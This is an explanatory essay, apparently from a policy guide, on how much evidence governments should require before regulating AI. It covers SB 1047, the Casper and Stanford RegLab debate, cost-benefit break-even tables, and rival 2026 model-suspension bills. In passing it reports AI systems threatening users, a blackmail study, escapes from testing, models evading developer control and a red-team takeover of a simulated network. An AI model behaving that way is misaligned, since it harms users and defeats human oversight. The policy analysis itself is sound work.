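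The 2025 report runs to nearly 300 pages, which few MPs' offices could read, but it opens with a short list of key findings and an executive summary. The 2026 edition also has a longer summary for policymakers. Keeping the report current is difficult. The writers finished the 2025 report in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, so Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. In October and November 2025 the team published two shorter updates, one on what AI systems could do and one on safeguards. The February 2026 edition came out before the escapes from testing in summer 2026, so a briefer who uses it now should add what has happened since.

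The AI report is usually compared with the reports of the United Nations climate panel, which takes several years over each round. Governments approve the panel's summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a chance to weaken the wording but also makes the summary awkward to reject later. Governments don't have to approve the AI report's wording, so it comes out much faster, but a government that dislikes the findings can more easily ignore them. The AI report also lacks the climate panel's fixed scale for turning words like "very unlikely" into probabilities. Such a scale would be simple to define, but the writers would then have to agree on probabilities for their claims.

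Politicians and their advisers do use the report. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited it when he warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He added that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. In California, the expert group that advised the governor on AI in 2025 borrowed the report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. The state passed its law on catastrophic AI risks later that year. The British government Kyle served in never introduced the comprehensive AI law it had promised.

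Legislators who read about a report second-hand can also miss its qualifications. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, wrote in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the 2026 report warned of AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report does describe such scenarios, but an MP who had read only Hunt's article would not learn that it also says current systems lack the abilities to bring them about, though they are improving.

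People who expect catastrophe can complain that a report written by committee understates the danger. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to predict too little change because their profession rewards restraint. A report that about 100 experts are willing to sign may be too cautious in the same way. Someone like Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, would say that even listing his view as one of several concedes too much.

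The opposite criticism is that a report devoted to risks makes remote dangers look better established than they are. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and that people can control by ordinary means. On that view, the report shouldn't list loss of control alongside fraud and cyberattacks, which have already hurt people. The report separates harms that have happened from those that may happen, but someone who skims the headings could miss the difference.

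## How much proof should a government ask for before it acts?

Two lawmakers can read the same safety report, believe every finding in it and still vote differently, because one thinks the findings justify a law and the other thinks they justify more research. Explaining the findings again won't help, because the lawmakers disagree about the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be before a government acts. They may also disagree about the burden of proof, which is who has to supply that evidence and loses if they can't. The burden matters a lot for predictive evidence, since nobody can prove that a future AI system will cause a disaster or that it won't.

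The International AI Safety Report calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for strong evidence may have no time left to protect people. AI's rapid change makes the second risk worse. If METR's trend continues, the software tasks that AI systems can handle will become about eleven times as long while lawmakers spend two years passing a law. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who has been working on an AI bill with two Republican senators, told Semafor that it was time to "act now and not wait".

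### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of enabling a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a weapon.

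Zoe Lofgren and other Californians in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote in a letter, quoted by Casper and colleagues, that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models and that the bill might damage American competitiveness. Newsom vetoed it that September and called for an approach based on empirical evidence, but he also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected in part that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

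"Little evidence of harm" can mean that advanced models have not yet caused mass casualties, which was true, or that there is little reason to expect them to, which the two sides disputed. A speaker who hears the phrase should ask which one the critic means. Test results can't show that mass casualties have already happened, and the absence of mass casualties so far only partly supports the claim that there is little reason to expect them.

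In a 2024 statement on the website of Stanford RegLab, a university group that studies regulation, seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They argued that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They still saw a role for government, since they also wanted AI developers to be more open.

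Other people who want more evidence ask about marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. If a search engine gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions as a chatbot, the chatbot adds little danger. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argued in December 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks. The question is sensible, but answering it requires measurements that outsiders often can't make without the developer's help.

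### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that a government relying on existing evidence will mostly see what companies choose to release and what researchers find easy to study. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers couldn't learn from the incident.

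Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily count openly hostile statements about a group, and developers can train a model to stop making them. The model may still associate that group with worse things in ways that are much harder to count. A lawmaker who looks only at the number of hostile statements will think the problem has gone away.

Casper and colleagues also point to researchers' financial ties to industry, citing a 2020 study that found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken funding from them. Five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 statement, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had business ties that it did not disclose. The website later added a note that several of the seventeen had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were.

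These ties are a good reason to check the statement's reasoning, but they don't make it wrong. Industry money doesn't push all the evidence toward reassurance either. Anthropic published both the blackmail study and the attack on HAWK. The complaint about disclosure is stronger than the one about funding, because a company can decide what to publish whatever its interests are.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

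In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues print three quotations calling for better evidence before action, hide the subject of each, and invite readers to guess who said them. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the Lofgren letter, and one from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990. The quotations sound much alike, and Casper and colleagues conclude that industries have often demanded more proof to delay rules they didn't want.

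The quiz is a fair warning about motives, but people facing a false alarm would also ask for better evidence. Whether a demand for proof is reasonable depends on the evidence already available.

By 1965 the evidence on smoking was settled. Doll and Hill had counted the deaths, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The evidence on climate change took longer to settle. Scientists had measured rising carbon dioxide since 1958 and understood why it traps heat, but in 1990 the United Nations climate panel still expected to need a decade or more to detect the human effect on temperature beyond doubt. An AI catastrophe has neither a count of victims nor well-tested physics behind it, so a person who asks for more evidence isn't behaving like a tobacco company in 1965. The comparison is closer on secrecy, because tobacco and oil companies knew things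 about their products that the public didn't, and AI companies test their models before anyone else can.

Ozone depletion is a closer match, because governments acted on a prediction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Spray cans came first partly because manufacturers had cheap substitutes. Countries agreed to cut overall production only in 1987, after the hole had appeared.

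Molina and Rowland could point to chemical reactions that other scientists could test in a laboratory, and no one can do that for superintelligence. It's also easy to pick, in hindsight, a prediction that came true. But the case shows that a government can take a cheap step on predictive evidence and leave the expensive one for later.

### Rules that restrict and rules that inform

Casper and colleagues build their main argument on a similar distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because many process rules produce the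 missing evidence.

They propose fifteen measures of this kind. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, pay for independent risk assessments, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, which was to set up a government institute that studies AI.

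They are too quick to dismiss the burden on companies. They call the risk of some companies having to do unneeded paperwork "practically negligible", which is reasonable for a registration form. But an independent assessment is more expensive and requires a company to show valuable secrets to outsiders. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this, but a new competitor may have made no such promise and may have less money.

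Another objection is that reports will lead to tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence is supposed to do. That is a good answer if lawmakers read the reports fairly, but they might not, given that the Danish councilors got more answers wrong when they disliked the figures.

In July 2025 the seventeen researchers and three others published a longer case for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science*, this time with a list of company ties. They conceded that tobacco companies had used uncertainty to block action, and wrote that governments shouldn't sit idle while the evidence is weak. Their proposals included:

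- incentives for developers to test models before release, and publication of the test conditions;
- a duty on major companies to tell the public more about their safety practices;
- monitoring of harms after release;
- legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, since a company's terms of service may currently let it ban them;
- stronger defenses that would help even without AI, such as better computer security and controls on sellers of biological materials.

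The two papers agree on more than the dispute over "evidence-based policy" suggests. Both recommend that governments start collecting evidence now, and both accept that costly restrictions need stronger evidence. They differ more on whether testing should be mandatory, which Casper and colleagues support, while the *Science* paper would only encourage testing. Neither paper specifies how strong the evidence for a ban would have to be.

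### The cost of a false alarm

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions create dangers too, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both acting and not acting. If a government delays an AI system that finds new drugs, it may prevent an accident, but some patients will die waiting for the drugs.

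Government precautions have caused harm before. In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak at an army base, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyze people, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Japan stopped its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity prices rose. In 2021 Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that people used less heating in cold weather as a result, and that this caused more deaths than the accident itself.

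A mistaken restriction on AI could also remain law after the fear behind it has passed, since legislators are rarely quick to repeal safety laws. Small companies may give up because they can't afford the lawyers that large companies use to comply. Less careful developers abroad may catch up. People who remember one false alarm may also ignore the next warning, which would be the worst result for anyone who thinks the danger is real.

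People who favor precaution reply that extinction, unlike a mistaken delay, can't be reversed. They're right that the two errors aren't equal. The swine flu program, for example, lasted less than three months. But some precautions are hard to undo, and any deaths a delay causes are permanent too.

The United States has already shut off an AI model without an agreed standard of proof. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut off its Fable 5 model, and access returned nineteen days later. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) describes the shutdown and argues that the country has no clear, public process for such decisions. Without one, outsiders have no agreed way to judge whether the shutdown was a false alarm.

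### Two bills and what they ask the government to show

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the department could do this only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

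Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin adds, in comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the department would have to explain why no alternative would prevent the disaster.

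A legal requirement can block a regulation even when the evidence of harm is settled. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, which was already known to cause cancer. Two years later a federal court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to protect people. Congress removed that requirement in 2016.

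The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill from July, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but makes it much easier for the government to act. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a preliminary judgment, then would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order if the developer asked for a hearing. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives the length of the first suspension under Anthropic's version, an unfinished 37-page draft.

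| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders a suspension | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| When the government must make its case | Before the suspension | At a hearing afterward, if the developer asks for one |
| Length of the first suspension | 45 days | Up to 45 days |
| Role of the courts | Decide the whole question afresh | Overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful |

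The same test result could therefore stop a model under one bill but not the other. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker but "pretty reasonable". He points out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit the emergency power if they didn't trust the president to use it fairly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who issues an order also holds the hearing on it. Anthropic had obvious reasons to prefer a judge, since it had just had a model shut off and also had a commercial interest.

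Neither bill gives a probability. "Imminent" probably excludes much of the evidence people use to argue that AI is dangerous, because a trend or an expert forecast rarely shows that a disaster is close. Even after a result like the one on the Zero Energy network, the department would need evidence that somebody could get around the models' safeguards and was likely to try. It couldn't point to an earlier disaster either. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents reported by leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

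After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and said it was probably time to revisit the thresholds. He agreed that the burden of proof shouldn't be so high that the government never uses the power, but he offered only further discussion. In early November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

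On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different standard, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under his proposal, the government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. It would be easier to prove that a model meets this standard, because evaluations can measure abilities directly and nobody would have to show that an attack was near. The debate would then be about where to set the limits.

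### When is a measure worth its cost?

The FRONTIER Act tells outside assessors to consider both the "probability and magnitude" of a model's benefits and risks. A simple calculation shows why both matter. A measure is worth taking if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of it that the measure would prevent > cost of the measure

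The break-even probability is the point at which the two sides are equal:

break-even probability = cost of the measure / (size of the harm × share prevented)

Suppose the danger is an AI-enabled cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage. The other figures below are also invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report test results and incidents | $100 million | 5% | 2% |
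| 45-day suspension of one model | $10 billion | 50% | 20% |
| Ban lasting several years | $60 billion | 90% | 67% |

Suppose three officials hear and understand the same warning, and all give it a likelihood ratio of 4. Because they start with different beliefs, the first moves from 1 percent to 4 percent, the second from 10 to 31, and the third from 50 to 80. That is enough for the first official to support a reporting duty, the second a suspension, and the third a ban. They could argue about the ban for months, but they already agree enough to pass the reporting duty.

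The second official should also expect to be wrong most of the time. At 31 percent, about two out of three such suspensions would be unnecessary, but on these figures they would still be worth their cost. An opponent of suspensions therefore needs a stronger argument than that false alarms will happen. She could argue that each false alarm costs more than $10 billion when the loss of public trust in warnings is included.

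Increasing the harm to $1 trillion cuts every break-even probability to a tenth, so the ban would break even at only about 7 percent. The method works less well for extinction, because there is no agreed dollar value for it and any very large number makes a ban look worthwhile at almost any probability. An advocate could then justify nearly any measure with a frightening enough story, and a ban might bring catastrophic risks of its own. But leaving extinction out of the calculation would be just as misleading. The unreliability of the probabilities matters a great deal when the argument rests on extinction, whereas anyone who puts the probability of the cyberattack above 2 percent reaches the same answer on reporting.

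The calculation probably also undervalues the reporting duty, because officials might learn from the reports that the danger is larger or smaller than they thought. If it is smaller, the country could avoid an unnecessary ban.

### Say which decision the evidence is for

A presenter who describes a frightening test result and stops leaves the audience to guess what she wants. A lawmaker who suspects that she wants a ban may reject evidence that he would have accepted as a reason for compulsory testing. She can avoid this by naming the measure:

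Two AI models with their safeguards off took over a simulated company network that nobody was defending in all 23 runs that finished. I think that's enough to require companies to test for this ability before release and report what they find. It isn't enough for a ban, because we don't know how often criminals could get past the safeguards. If tests showed that they usually could, I'd support suspending the model until the company fixed the problem.

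The last sentence is an example of what the *Science* paper calls an if-then protocol, in which people agree in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. A worried official and a doubtful one can make such an agreement without first settling how likely that evidence is, and the doubtful one gives up little if the evidence never appears.

Skeptics who say "there isn't enough evidence" should also say which policy the evidence is too weak to justify. Someone who opposes a ban for this reason may have no objection to requiring incident reports, and should say so.

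A presenter who wants a ban needs more than test results. She also has to argue that the harm would be very large and that milder measures would fail, and she has to be honest about the ban's drawbacks. It may help to start the meeting by asking the lawmaker what he would need to see before voting for a ban. If he says a disaster, another test result is unlikely to change his vote, and she could use the time to discuss a reporting requirement instead.
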